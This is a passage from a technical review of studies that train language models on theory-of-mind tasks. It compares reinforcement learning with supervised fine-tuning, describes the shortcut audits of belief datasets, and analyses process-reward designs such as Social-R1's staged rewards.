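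Nine hundred questions per dataset is also very few, especially since a program built many of them from the same template. More varied questions might have helped, though more from the same template probably would not have. Lu and colleagues' models improved on ToMi without training on it, but ToMi's stories resemble Hi-ToM's much more than OpenToM's do. When Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM, accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62% to 71%. The failure to transfer may therefore come more from the data than from reinforcement learning.

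### Whether training on mathematics and code helps

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 learned to write long reasoning traces largely through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other checkable tasks. They could be better at questions about mental states, even without training on such questions, simply because they work through a story more carefully.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested whether the skill carries over to altered versions of classic belief tests. Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to such tests made GPT-3 fail. Because models may since have been trained on Ullman's examples, the researchers wrote new ones. In one, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes", and the model is asked what he believes is inside. When Anthropic's Claude had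 to reply without a reasoning trace, it answered "Nike shoes", then corrected itself when asked why. With a trace, it answered correctly the first time.

Claude had a perfect score on the standard Sally–Anne test both with and without reasoning. On the altered tests, it failed two variants either way. On the other ten questions, it scored 10 out of 10 with reasoning and 7 out of 10 without.

In one of those two variants, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu then comes back and enters the room, where the flower is in plain view, so the expected answer is that he will look for it on the suitcase. All four reasoning models failed, including GPT-5. In its trace, Claude called the story a classic false belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models failed because the question requires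 picturing the scene. The wording may also have contributed. The story ends by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and it is defensible to say that he still thinks the flower is on the chest as he opens the door.

They interpret the overall gain as robustness, meaning that reasoning helps a model find answers it was already capable of finding but adds no new way of thinking about minds. The evidence is thin, with only one or two questions per variant. It also comes from running the same Claude model with reasoning on and off, so it measures the benefit of writing a reasoning trace and can't isolate the effect of the training that taught Claude to write one.

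Scores from a 2025 paper by Hyunwoo Kim and others suggest that some of the gains could come from more reasoning making models quicker to assume that a character is mistaken. This habit helps on a Sally–Anne test, where the character does hold a false belief. On a paraphrased version of ToMi, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high increased its accuracy on false-belief questions from 62.5% to 99.5% but reduced its accuracy on true-belief questions from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving its average at 64.0%. Not all reasoning models show this pattern. With more effort, OpenAI's o1 improved from 37.0% to 49.0% on true-belief questions and barely changed on false-belief ones.

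Gong and colleagues compared reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts on three datasets. ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state in short scenarios. ToMATO contains questions about what the speakers in a conversation think, want and feel. Each cell gives percent accuracy, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models compared | ToMBench | ToMATO | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
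| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 76.3 → 80.1 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 69.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 67.4 → 72.9 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 55.8 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 75.4 → 77.5 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 58.6 → 68.0 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 79.7 → 81.8 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 60.7 → 74.7 |

Reasoning raised accuracy for every pair of models on ToMBench and lowered it for every pair on ToMATO. The largest drop was R1's on Hi-ToM, and the gap was even wider on fourth-order questions, where R1 scored 19.6% and V3 scored 60.8%. Gong and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, but a limit on output length may explain much of it. They capped most outputs at 2,048 tokens, and R1's wrong answers cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, roughly where that cap would cut them off. When they made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after at most 1,500 tokens and give an answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%,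 as one would expect if it had often run out of space before answering. The losses on ToMATO are smaller but harder to attribute to the cap, because long outputs played less of a role there.

Newer and much stronger models have not closed the gap. You et al. wrote questions in which each additional mind really depends on a different event, and asked four models from 2026 to answer directly. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 20.0% on fourth-order questions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. Even when prompted to reason step by step, it got only 42% of the fourth-order questions about narratives right. In a small test where people could not reread the stories, they got about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right.

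## Shortcuts in belief datasets and training without them

Lu and colleagues suspected that stories built from templates contain patterns that a model can learn instead of reasoning about beliefs, and so did Sarangi and Salam in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. Neither team searched the datasets for these patterns, but Zhong and colleagues did, in work presented at ICML 2026. They first trained a model on Hi-ToM. Like the earlier models, it did better on third- and fourth-order questions (over 95%) than on first- and second-order ones (89.5%), and its reasoning traces made little sense. They then checked the stories by hand and found a rule that gave the correct answer to almost every question.

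Zhong and colleagues then searched eight datasets for shortcuts and found them in four: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. Both 2025 studies had trained only on datasets from these four. When Zhong's team trained on the other four, reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which it had not done in Lu and colleagues' study.

### Two audits

In one audit, the researchers gave a language model a small sample of solved questions, balanced across question types, orders and answers. They asked it for rules that might produce the answers without reasoning, such as "choose the option that overlaps most with the last container mentioned". They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. The baseline was the score from random guessing or from always giving the most common answer, whichever was higher. A rule counted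 as a shortcut if it beat the baseline by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. For example, with four equally common answers, the baseline is 25%, so a rule has to score at least 45%.

The other audit measures how well surface features predict which option is correct. Such features include an option's length and the number of words it shares with the story. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the feature Z reduces uncertainty about the correctness Y:

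$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Here H(Y), the entropy of Y, is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the feature, and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty after seeing it. Dividing the difference by H(Y) gives a score between 0 (the feature gives no information about the answer) and 1 (it determines the answer). Suppose every question has two options and the longer one is correct 80% of the time. The uncertainty is 1 bit without the lengths and −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits, with them, so the score is 0.28.

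Zhong and colleagues average the scores of all features and flag a dataset if the average is 0.15 or more. A single feature scores 0.15 when it predicts the correct one of two options about 72% of the time. Averaging is a weakness because several features that don't predict the answer can hide one that does. If option length scored 0.28 and three other features scored 0, the average would be 0.07 and the dataset would not be flagged.

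The table shows the main rules for the four datasets that failed. According to the researchers, these rules score over ten percentage points higher than GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Rule | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's place when the outermost character leaves | 95% |
| ExploreToM | For rooms, name the only or most prominent room; for containers, the last one mentioned | 87% |
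| FANToM | Say "yes" if the person's name appears in the excerpt; reject any option containing "does not provide" | 86% where the rules apply |
| ToMi | For "really" or "now", give the last container; for "beginning", the first | 75% |

These rules undermine ExploreToM the most. The rule about rooms applies to 58% of its questions and answers 98% of those correctly, so most of the dataset requires almost no attention to anyone's beliefs.

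The ToMi rules, by contrast, apply to questions about where the object really is or where it was at the start. These questions don't involve beliefs, so looking up the location is the right way to answer them. The better evidence against ToMi is still the 77.5% that Le and colleagues obtained in 2019 with rules that ignore the characters.

In FANToM, someone whose name appears in the excerpt has usually heard the fact, so the "yes" rule is close to the reasoning the question is meant to require. Neither FANToM rule applies to the two-option belief questions on which Sarangi and Salam's model improved so much. The measure of shared words is more relevant to those questions, because a model can learn to pick the option that shares fewer words with the transcript.

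### Checking the Hi-ToM rule

The outermost character is the one whose mind comes first in the question, such as A in "where does A think B thinks the ball is?" Suppose A and B are in a room with a ball in a box. A leaves. B, who saw A leave, moves the ball to a basket and then leaves too. A has no reason to think that B's belief has changed, so A thinks B thinks the ball is in the box. The rule also gives "box", because the ball was there when A left. But the rule fails when the question is "where does B think A thinks the ball is?" B knows that A missed the move, so the right answer is still "box". The rule gives "basket", because B is now the outermost character and the ball was in the basket when B left.

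He and colleagues deliberately avoided a simpler flaw of older datasets, in which the answer was always one of the last containers in the story. In Hi-ToM, the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the four quarters of the text (28.7%, 27.2%, 18.8% and 25.3%). This prevents a model from finding the answer by position, but a rule based on who leaves when can still work.

Zhong and colleagues report that their rule answers 95% of Hi-ToM correctly and 99% of the third- and fourth-order questions. These figures are hard to reconcile with how He and colleagues describe their generator, which picks the characters in a question at random. In a one-chapter story where nobody makes claims afterwards, the right answer is always where the object was when the first of the named characters left, because they were never all together after that. The outermost character is the first to leave in half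 of the second-order questions and a quarter of the fourth-order ones. In the rest, the rule is right only if the object was in the same place when the outermost character left as when the first one did. If each character moves the object half of the time, as in the generator, the rule should get about two thirds of the second-order questions right and roughly half of the fourth-order ones. It also fails on the fourth-order question about the tomato, where Gracie is the outermost character. The tomato was in the red bucket when Gracie left, but the right answer is the red envelope.

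The researchers may have run a slightly different rule from the one they describe. Using the exit of whichever named character left first would come much closer to 99%. That rule is a strange shortcut because it gives the correct result of the nested reasoning in one step. A model that had learned it would do as well on questions that nest four characters' beliefs as on questions that nest two.

### What training on flawed data does

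To find out how shortcuts affect training, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, using SFT and reinforcement learning with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the models wrote a trace before answering and earned one point for the format and one for the right answer. Without reasoning, they were prompted to answer immediately and rewarded only for the right answer. The table gives percent accuracy on ExploreToM and on Hi-ToM, which was not in the training data.

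| Model and test | Untrained | SFT | RL with reasoning | RL without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B on ExploreToM | 49.5 | 96.4 | 93.2 | 95.8 |
| 7B on ExploreToM | 62.0 | 95.8 | 94.3 | 96.1 |
| 3B on Hi-ToM | 38.5 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| 7B on Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 34.2 | 35.3 | 34.0 |

All three methods raised accuracy on ExploreToM above 93% but lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM below its level before training. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* had reported a similar loss. The smaller model did about as well on ExploreToM as the larger one, and the researchers suggest that learning a simple rule takes little capacity.

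They also note that the methods' ranking at 7B is the reverse of the one they later found on clean data. The ranking does reverse, but less than two points separate the best method from the worst, and all score close to the maximum, so it is safer to conclude that the ExploreToM results don't show which method is better.

A judge model rated the traces' logical consistency at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 after it, while their faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8. The trained model rarely invented events, but it no longer reasoned from the story's events to an answer. Lu and colleagues' smaller models showed a similar collapse in reasoning.

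Zhong and colleagues attribute all of these results to the shortcuts, since they occurred with every training method. But they did not train on a version of ExploreToM without the shortcuts, which would have been the natural control. Their transfer test is also hard to interpret because Hi-ToM has regularities of its own. A model that has learned to name the last container will do badly on stories where the answer depends on who left first, and this mismatch alone could lower its score below the untrained model's.

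### Training on OpenToM and ToMATO

The four datasets that passed were OpenToM, ToMATO, and two sets of questions about videos, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives its characters tastes, personalities and motives. In one story, Sam loves rubber ducks, but Amy thinks he hates them. They both notice a rubber duck in a bucket. Amy is considerate and wants to spare Sam the sight of it, so she moves it to her backpack. Sam sees her do it, but she doesn't notice him.

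The questions are about whether Sam thinks the duck is still in its original place, where exactly he thinks it is, whether it has become harder for him to reach, and how he feels about what Amy did. The expected answer to the last question is that he resents it, because he loves the duck and knows Amy took it, but doesn't know she meant it kindly.

Amy's mistake about Sam's taste is meant to prevent a shortcut. If considerate characters always knew what others liked, the word "considerate" would predict a positive attitude. Xu and colleagues therefore randomly gave characters false beliefs about each other's tastes. They also revised 17.8% of the drafts by hand because phrases in them gave answers away or repeated the wording of the questions.

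Zhong and colleagues trained on 2,800 OpenToM questions. The table shows percent accuracy for the 7B model, averaged over three training runs.

| Question | Untrained | SFT | RL without reasoning | RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in its first place? First order | 49 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Still in its first place? Second order | 51 | 85 | 84 | 91 |
| Exact place, first order | 48 | 96 | 93 | 97 |
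| Exact place, second order | 33 | 68 | 71 | 85 |
| Fullness or access, first order | 55 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| Fullness or access, second order | 53 | 79 | 82 | 87 |
| Attitude | 36 | 65 | 36 | 76 |
| Average | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning and SFT both score 95% on first-order questions. The advantage of reinforcement learning comes from second-order questions (87.7% against 77.3%) and attitude questions. This pattern is consistent with the written reasoning being useful, because tracking a second person's beliefs takes an extra step, which the model can write out in its trace.

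Reinforcement learning without reasoning has a low average because of one question type, attitude, on which its accuracy stayed at 36%, close to chance for three options. On the other six types it averaged 85.8%, about the same as SFT at 86.2%. Zhong and colleagues think that the logical turns in attitude questions are hard to master without writing them out. It may also be that a model answering with a single word often gives the same word in all eight samples, which leaves no differences for GRPO to learn from.

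If training with rewards but without reasoning does no better than SFT, the gain seems to come from practising the reasoning. Rewards are one way to do that, and fine-tuning on good written traces would be another. Zhong and colleagues left this out because the traces have to come from people or a stronger model, which would make the comparison unequal. That is a fair choice when supervision is expensive, but it leaves open whether reinforcement learning is better than imitating good reasoning.

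The differences are smaller on ToMATO, whose questions are about conversations. Reinforcement learning scored 90.0% with reasoning and 87.1% without it, while SFT scored 87.9%. On the video questions, a version of the model that can process images scored 83.3% on MMToM, compared with 74.3% for SFT, and 81.1% on MuMA-ToM, compared with 75.2% for SFT.

### New orders, new settings and altered stories

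A model trained only on OpenToM's first-order questions scored 74.3% on second-order ones after reinforcement learning and 65.3% after SFT, up from 45.7% before training. These scores were lower than its first-order scores of 95% and 93%, as expected of a model that reasons step by step, whereas on Hi-ToM accuracy had risen with question order. The same test on ToMATO gave second-order scores of 84.8% after reinforcement learning and 81.7% after SFT.

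The researchers also had GPT-5 move OpenToM's household stories to a hospital, a museum and an airport. On the moved stories, the model scored one point lower after reinforcement learning and seven points lower after SFT. This shows that the skill doesn't depend on household vocabulary. However, the plots stayed the same, so any shortcut in them would still have worked.

Transfer to other datasets was more modest. The gain on ExploreToM, from 62% to 71%, is less convincing because simple rules can answer up to 91% of that dataset. The best evidence that the skill carries over from one clean dataset to another comes from ToMATO, which passed the audits. The model trained on OpenToM improved there by 2.9 points, from 67.5% to 70.4%, while the SFT model fell to 56.8%.

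A stricter test changes the meaning of a story. GPT-5 identified the words that the answer depends on and changed as few of them as possible, for example "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed but the story still made sense. A model that ignored those words would give its old answer, which was now wrong.

| Model | OpenToM, original | OpenToM, altered | ToMATO, original | ToMATO, altered |
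|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.1 | 66.0 | 87.9 | 73.8 |
| RL with reasoning | 89.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 85.3 |

On OpenToM, accuracy fell by 7.9 points on the altered stories for the model trained by reinforcement learning and by 17.1 points for the SFT model. From these scores, Zhong and colleagues calculate a lower bound on how often a model that got the original right also got the altered version right. The model trained by reinforcement learning got 89.1% of the original questions right and 18.8% of the altered ones wrong. Even if all of these errors fell on questions it had originally answered correctly, it would have got 89.1 − 18.8 = 70.3% right in both versions, which is 79% of the originals it got right. For the SFT model, the bound is 59%. The bound adds no information beyond the two accuracies, though, and the researchers could have counted the pairs directly.

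This is the strongest result in the study. It shows that the trained model usually takes the decisive words into account. An untrained model shows no sign of doing so, scoring 45% before the changes and 46% after. The result doesn't show how the trained model uses those words. A link from "loves the object" and "someone took it away" to "negative attitude" would still work after these edits, whether or not the model represents Sam as a person with a point of view. De Haan and colleagues would call the improvement robustness rather than a new ability.

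### Traces and attention maps

When Zhong and colleagues gave the untrained model the trained model's traces, without their final answers, its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO. Lu and colleagues had run a similar test with GPT-4o-mini, and the same doubt applies here, that a trace may hint at the answer, especially when there are only two or three options. Still, empty or false traces could hardly have helped this much. Two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, rated the logical consistency of the OpenToM traces at 8.3 out of 10, up from 4.2 before training.

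Three doctoral students sorted the remaining errors. In about half, the model had lost track of whose belief or which object the question was about, for instance by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. In about 15%, it reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option. To address the first kind of error, the researchers tried an extra reward for naming the right minds in the right order, an early case of rewarding reasoning steps.

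They also looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier word when it writes the next one. In one story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, but Grant moves the banana away. The models are asked how Matthew feels about it. While the trained model wrote its reasoning, its attention was concentrated on the two relevant sentences. The untrained model and the models trained by SFT or without reasoning spread their attention over irrelevant details.

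The students also marked the sentences needed to answer each of 100 questions. In 89% of cases, the three sentences the trained model attended to most included all the marked ones. The researchers do not report this figure for the other models, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to training.

Even with that figure, the maps would be weak evidence of cause. They average over the last layer only, and earlier layers may have determined the answer. A model that writes "Grant moved the banana" will naturally attend to the sentence that says so, whether or not that sentence affects its answer. Deleting the sentence, or blocking attention to it, would be a better test.

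### How clean the clean datasets are

"Shortcut-free" means only that these two audits found no shortcuts, and Zhong and colleagues concede that some may remain. The rule audit can find only rules that a language model can propose and a short program can carry out. It is good at catching rules about rooms and exits, but probably worse at catching patterns in how people express wishes or annoyance. The researchers conclude that questions about intentions are more resistant to shortcuts than questions about beliefs. That may be true, but shortcuts in questions about intentions would also be harder for their method to find.

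OpenToM gives some reason for caution. Its stories have two main characters and one important move, and they state outright whether the other character noticed it. A model can answer many first-order questions about location from that statement alone. A Llama 2 model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned scored 0.936 out of 1 on the first-order questions about fullness and access, while agreement between people was 0.855. The model probably learned some of the conventions behind the stored answers, since it matched them better than people matched each other.

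None of the clean datasets goes beyond second-order questions, because Zhong and colleagues found no higher-order data without heavy shortcuts. They also acknowledge the objection in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) that most theory of mind tests measure whether a model can predict what others will do, not whether it adapts its own behaviour to a new partner.

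### Fitting the three studies together

The papers' results agree more than their titles suggest. Lu and colleagues trained and tested on datasets that later failed the audits, and found SFT at least as good as reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues found almost the same on ExploreToM. When a simple rule gives the answers, a model can learn the rule by either method, and writing out the reasoning doesn't help. On OpenToM, writing out the reasoning does help, mostly when the model has to consider two minds.

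Data quality may not be the whole explanation, because the studies also used different learning rates, which determine how far a model's weights move at each training step. Lu and colleagues used 0.00001 for SFT and 0.0000005 for reinforcement learning, while Zhong and colleagues report 0.000001 for SFT and 0.00002 for reinforcement learning. In each study, the better-performing method had a learning rate 20 times as high as the other's. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the methods and batch sizes differ. Zhong and colleagues' low rate was enough for SFT to reach 96% on ExploreToM, but a higher rate might have narrowed the six-point gap on OpenToM.

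The lack of transfer in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* also fits, since the model was trained only on datasets that failed the audits. Training on OpenToM itself works much better, but this doesn't show that the model learns a general skill. Sarangi and Salam (2026) add in a later version of their study, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, that gains on unseen tests came and went unpredictably during training and did not extend to other unseen tests. Zhong and colleagues' gain of 2.9 points on ToMATO is an average over three runs, which makes a fluke less likely, but it is small enough for this warning to matter.

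*ToM-Synth* (Hou, Huang and colleagues) objects to any training on evaluation benchmarks, arguing that it produces narrow overfitting. It instead proposes training data built from 6,912 structured social units. The objection applies to OpenToM and ToMATO even if they contain no shortcuts, because both are evaluation benchmarks.

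## Rewarding the steps of social reasoning

Cleaner data makes it harder to find the right answer without reasoning, but training on answers alone gives the same reward whether a model works the answer out from the story or picks an option first and justifies it afterwards. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calls picking first and justifying afterwards "answer-driven backfilling". According to *ZenGen* (2026), a report on a family of models trained for social reasoning, a model can find the right option through a telltale word, a general assumption about how people behave, or a fact that only the narrator knows.

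A process reward is meant to prevent this by scoring the intermediate steps as well as the answer. But no program can check whether "she is probably embarrassed" follows from a story, so the score usually comes from a language model, which has only the written trace as evidence.

One of Wu and colleagues' questions is about Grimmo, a small robot who lives underground among walls covered in glowing fungi and has never seen the sky or a human. Grimmo stretches out his arms and spins slowly, like a top or a dancer. The options are that he is imitating a floating cloud, a rotating planet, a dancer's turn, or a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind. He could only have seen the mushroom. A model trained on answers alone started by reading the options, noticed that the story mentions a dancer, and went back and forth, mostly favouring the dancer. It never mentioned in its trace that Grimmo hadn't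 met a human.

### Eight hundred harder questions

The Grimmo question comes from ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 multiple-choice questions that Wu and colleagues published in March 2026 for training and testing. The questions cover beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge, and non-literal remarks such as jokes and white lies. One of the researchers and a psychology graduate student wrote the questions, and ten other graduate students from computer science and social psychology checked them. Two people answered each question independently, and the group revised any question on which the two disagreed.

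Many of the questions change one detail of a familiar test. For example, Mary and Mike find a hammer on top of a transparent box. Mike leaves, and Mary puts the hammer inside. When he returns, the model has to say where Mary expects him to think the hammer is. The answer is "in the box" because Mike can see through the side, whereas in a standard false-belief story it would be "on the box".

OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 88% and 87% on Lu and colleagues' easier questions, but only 59% and 61% on ToMBench-Hard. Human experts scored 87% according to the paper's text and 89% according to its table. The models did worst on questions about intentions, where o3 got 38% right and GPT-5 got 26%.

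Some of the stored answers are debatable, though. In one question, Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums and historic districts. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the model has to choose where. The stored answer is a museum and heritage tour, although nothing in the story suggests that Ethan likes museums. In a similar question that makes more sense, a career-minded lawyer invites a painter out, and the expected answer is an art gallery, because people often choose an outing to suit their guest. The Isabella question seems to have the wrong guest. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek, which is at least as reasonable, but Wu and colleagues present this as a failure.

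### Four stages and how to score them

Wu and colleagues take their stages from social information processing, a psychological theory of how people get from noticing something to responding to it. The model should encode the cues in the story, interpret them as signs of what the characters think and feel, clarify the characters' goals, and only then choose a response. In Grimmo's case, the cue is that he has never seen the sky or a human. The interpretation is that he can't know about planets or dancers. His goal is to copy something from his surroundings, so the response is the mushroom.

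For the structure reward, GPT-4o reads the trace and scores it from 0 to 1 on whether it goes through the stages in order. It is instructed to ignore whether the answer is correct. It lowers the score if the trace mentions the options before drawing any inferences, argues backwards from an answer, skips a stage or reasons in circles.

The content reward measures whether the cues, interpretations and goals are right, and it comes from a separate model that Wu and colleagues trained. They gave o3 each story with the correct answer and had it write a reference analysis in four stages. They then sampled 42,000 traces from ten points in a training run, and GPT-5 scored each trace by how closely it matched o3's analysis. A trace that missed key facts could get at most 0.2, and one that misread a character's mental state at most 0.5. From these scores, the researchers formed 20,000 pairs of a better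 and a worse trace and trained the reward model, which has 4 billion parameters, to tell them apart. They gave priority to pairs in which the worse trace still reached the right answer, where an answer reward can't distinguish the two.

The length reward discourages traces that are very short, very long or repetitive. For a trace of length L, it is

$$R_{\text{len}} = R_{\text{rep}} \cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{L-400}{50}\right) \cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{2500-L}{50}\right)$$

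where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. A trace of length 500 keeps 88% of its reward, one of length 400 keeps half, and one of length 300 keeps 12%. The factor R_rep is 1 until more than a tenth of the word sequences are repetitions, and then it falls quickly. At two tenths, it is 0.45.

### Combining the rewards

The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} \cdot \bigl(2R_{\text{out}} + \tau\, w\,(R_{\text{struct}} + R_{\text{content}})\bigr) \cdot R_{\text{len}}$$

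where R_fmt is the reward for using the right tags and R_out the reward for the right answer. The weight w starts at 1 and grows during training as 1 + γt/T, where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. The model therefore first learns to get answers right, and the steps gain importance later. The paper's description of the formula leaves τ and γ open, so an example has to assume values for them.

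Suppose τ is 0.5, training has just begun (so w is 1), all traces have an acceptable length, and the format and answer rewards are each either 1 or 0. The model writes five outputs for one question, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

| Output | Structure | Content | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good trace | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.90 | 1.45 |
| Right answer, justified afterwards | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.88 |
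| Wrong answer, good trace | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | −0.33 |
| Wrong answer, poor trace | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.94 |
| Right answer, good trace, bad format | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.07 |

The output with the justification added afterwards still gets a high reward, but a lower one than the output with the good trace. A format error cancels the other rewards, so a careful, correct output with a missing tag scores lower than a wrong answer with a poor trace. The length reward also multiplies the whole sum. If the first trace had a length of 300, its reward would fall from 2.90 to 0.35. This should keep traces from shrinking to a few words, as they did in Lu and colleagues' small models.

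The wrong answer with the good trace earns 0.85, which is below average in this group, so training makes the output less likely. But if all five answers were wrong, the same output would probably be above average, and training would reinforce it, including its wrong answer. An answer reward alone would teach the model nothing from such a group. Process rewards thus let the model learn from questions it always gets wrong, but they risk reinforcing wrong answers that have good traces.

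The size of this risk depends on the open constants. When τ times w exceeds 1, a wrong answer with a perfect trace earns more than a right answer with a worthless one. If τ is 0.5 and γ is 1, the two earn the same reward at the very end of training.

### How much the step rewards added

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 700 of the questions and kept 100 for testing. They also tested the models on seven other sets of social reasoning questions. The table shows each model's average percent accuracy over all eight tests and includes versions trained without one of the rewards.

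| Training | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| Answer and format only | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Without the length reward | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| Without the structure reward | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| Without the content reward | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| All rewards | 68.8 | 72.7 |

For comparison, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 70.7% and o3 74.5%. The answer reward alone accounts for about half of the 4B model's improvement and four fifths of the 8B model's. Much of this improvement comes from SimpleToM, which tests whether a model can use what someone knows to predict and judge that person's behaviour. The 8B model's score on SimpleToM rose from 61.8% to 94.3% without any reward for its reasoning. For the 8B model, then, practice on hard questions mattered more than supervising its reasoning steps.

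The 8B model's gains from the step rewards are also concentrated in two tests, ToMBench-Hard (12.4 points) and Hi-ToM (8.5 points). Its average gain on the other six was only 0.6 points. Hi-ToM is one of the datasets in which Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts. The ToMBench-Hard score is an unweighted average of six categories, and the reported accuracies imply that one category has only seven questions. Of the test's 100 questions, the untrained model got 42 right, the model trained on answers got 56, and the model with all rewards got 68. The 12-question gap between the last two is encouraging but could still be due in large part to chance. The 4B model's gains from the step rewards are more convincing because they appear on seven of the eight tests.

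Removing any one of the three step rewards eliminated almost all of the 8B model's improvement over using none of them. The rewards may only work together, but the differences may also be no larger than those between two training runs with the same settings.

Some of these figures also contain errors. The main table gives the 4B model the same ToMBench-Hard score, 44.2%, without the content reward as without the structure reward. But in the detailed results, the model without the content reward averages 60.6% across the six categories, well above the 48.5% of the model with all rewards. If the detailed results are right, removing the content reward helped on the test the researchers designed that reward for, and the model's average in the table above should be 67.2%. Without the structure reward, the 8B and 4B models have identical ToMBench results in all six categories, so one row is almost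 certainly a copy.

Human reviewers also checked 80 traces from each version, stage by stage. With all rewards, the 8B model interpreted the cues correctly in 77.5% of traces, compared with 71.3% without the content reward. The difference is in the expected direction but amounts to five traces.

### Rules, checklists and known beliefs

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, from October 2026, prescribes the form of the steps instead of using a judge to shape them. It addresses a common failure in which a model correctly infers what someone believes but doesn't use this to predict what the person will do. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker secretly replaces it with almond milk. Before answering what Noor will do, the model has to write a rule, for example that if Noor believes the pitcher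 contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. A program adds 0.5 to the reward if the format is correct, which requires the word "if", and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. It also adds 2 for a correct answer and subtracts 2 for a wrong one.

Most of the rule-writing models' 7.2-point advantage over free-form reasoning depended on a warm-up, in which they practised on up to 83 rules per dataset written by GPT-5-mini. The free-form models had no such practice. When the rule-writing models also went without it, their advantage shrank to 0.8 points.

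The required form also didn't ensure that the rules made sense. In a story where Noah leaves the patio before someone moves a sweater out of a bucket, the smallest model wrote, "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket." It then correctly answered that he would look in the bucket. When the researchers gave the models' rules to GPT-4o-mini, rules from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters lowered its accuracy, while rules from larger models mostly raised it. The researchers acknowledge that their reward doesn't check whether a rule is correct or whether the model used it.

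In the first stage of *ZenGen* (July 2026), the reward depends on the type of question. For open-ended questions about beliefs, a judge gives up to two points on each of five criteria, such as whether the response explains where a belief came from and separates it from fact. For questions with a stored answer, a program checks the response against that answer.

The second stage adds a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each question that calls for careful reasoning. Some criteria cover the answer, and others cover the reasoning, such as what the character could observe. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets, so a wrong answer can still earn a partial reward. With one criterion for the answer and three for the reasoning, all weighted equally, a wrong answer that met all three reasoning criteria would score 0.75, and a right answer that met none of them would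 score 0.25. Training on other questions with checked answers is meant to keep the model accurate.

*ZenGen* also uses a stronger teacher model to guide training during this stage. It raises the advantage of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers the advantage of the rest. Tokens in the same output can therefore have different advantages, unlike in plain GRPO.

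The 8B model's average over five tests rose from 64.9% to 68.7% after the first stage and 72.6% after the second. A 27B model went from 75.5% to 79.1% and then 79.8%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 78.4%. Both stages also included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from stronger models, so these results don't show how much the judged rewards contributed.

BASIS, a project that began in February 2026, rewards a model for working out what its user wrongly believes. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer whose command-line tool fails with a certificate error because it never receives the certificate settings. The programmer thinks the tool misreads the file paths and asks the assistant to change them, which won't fix the error. The researchers also had experts examine 100 real conversations between programmers and coding assistants. The experts found that 47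 began with an incomplete or incorrect instruction, and that the assistant noticed the problem and acted on it in only nine of those 47.

In training, the model sees up to ten turns of a user's actions and then writes down the user's belief, the user's profile and a solution. The reward is

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{belief}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{profile}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{solution}}$$

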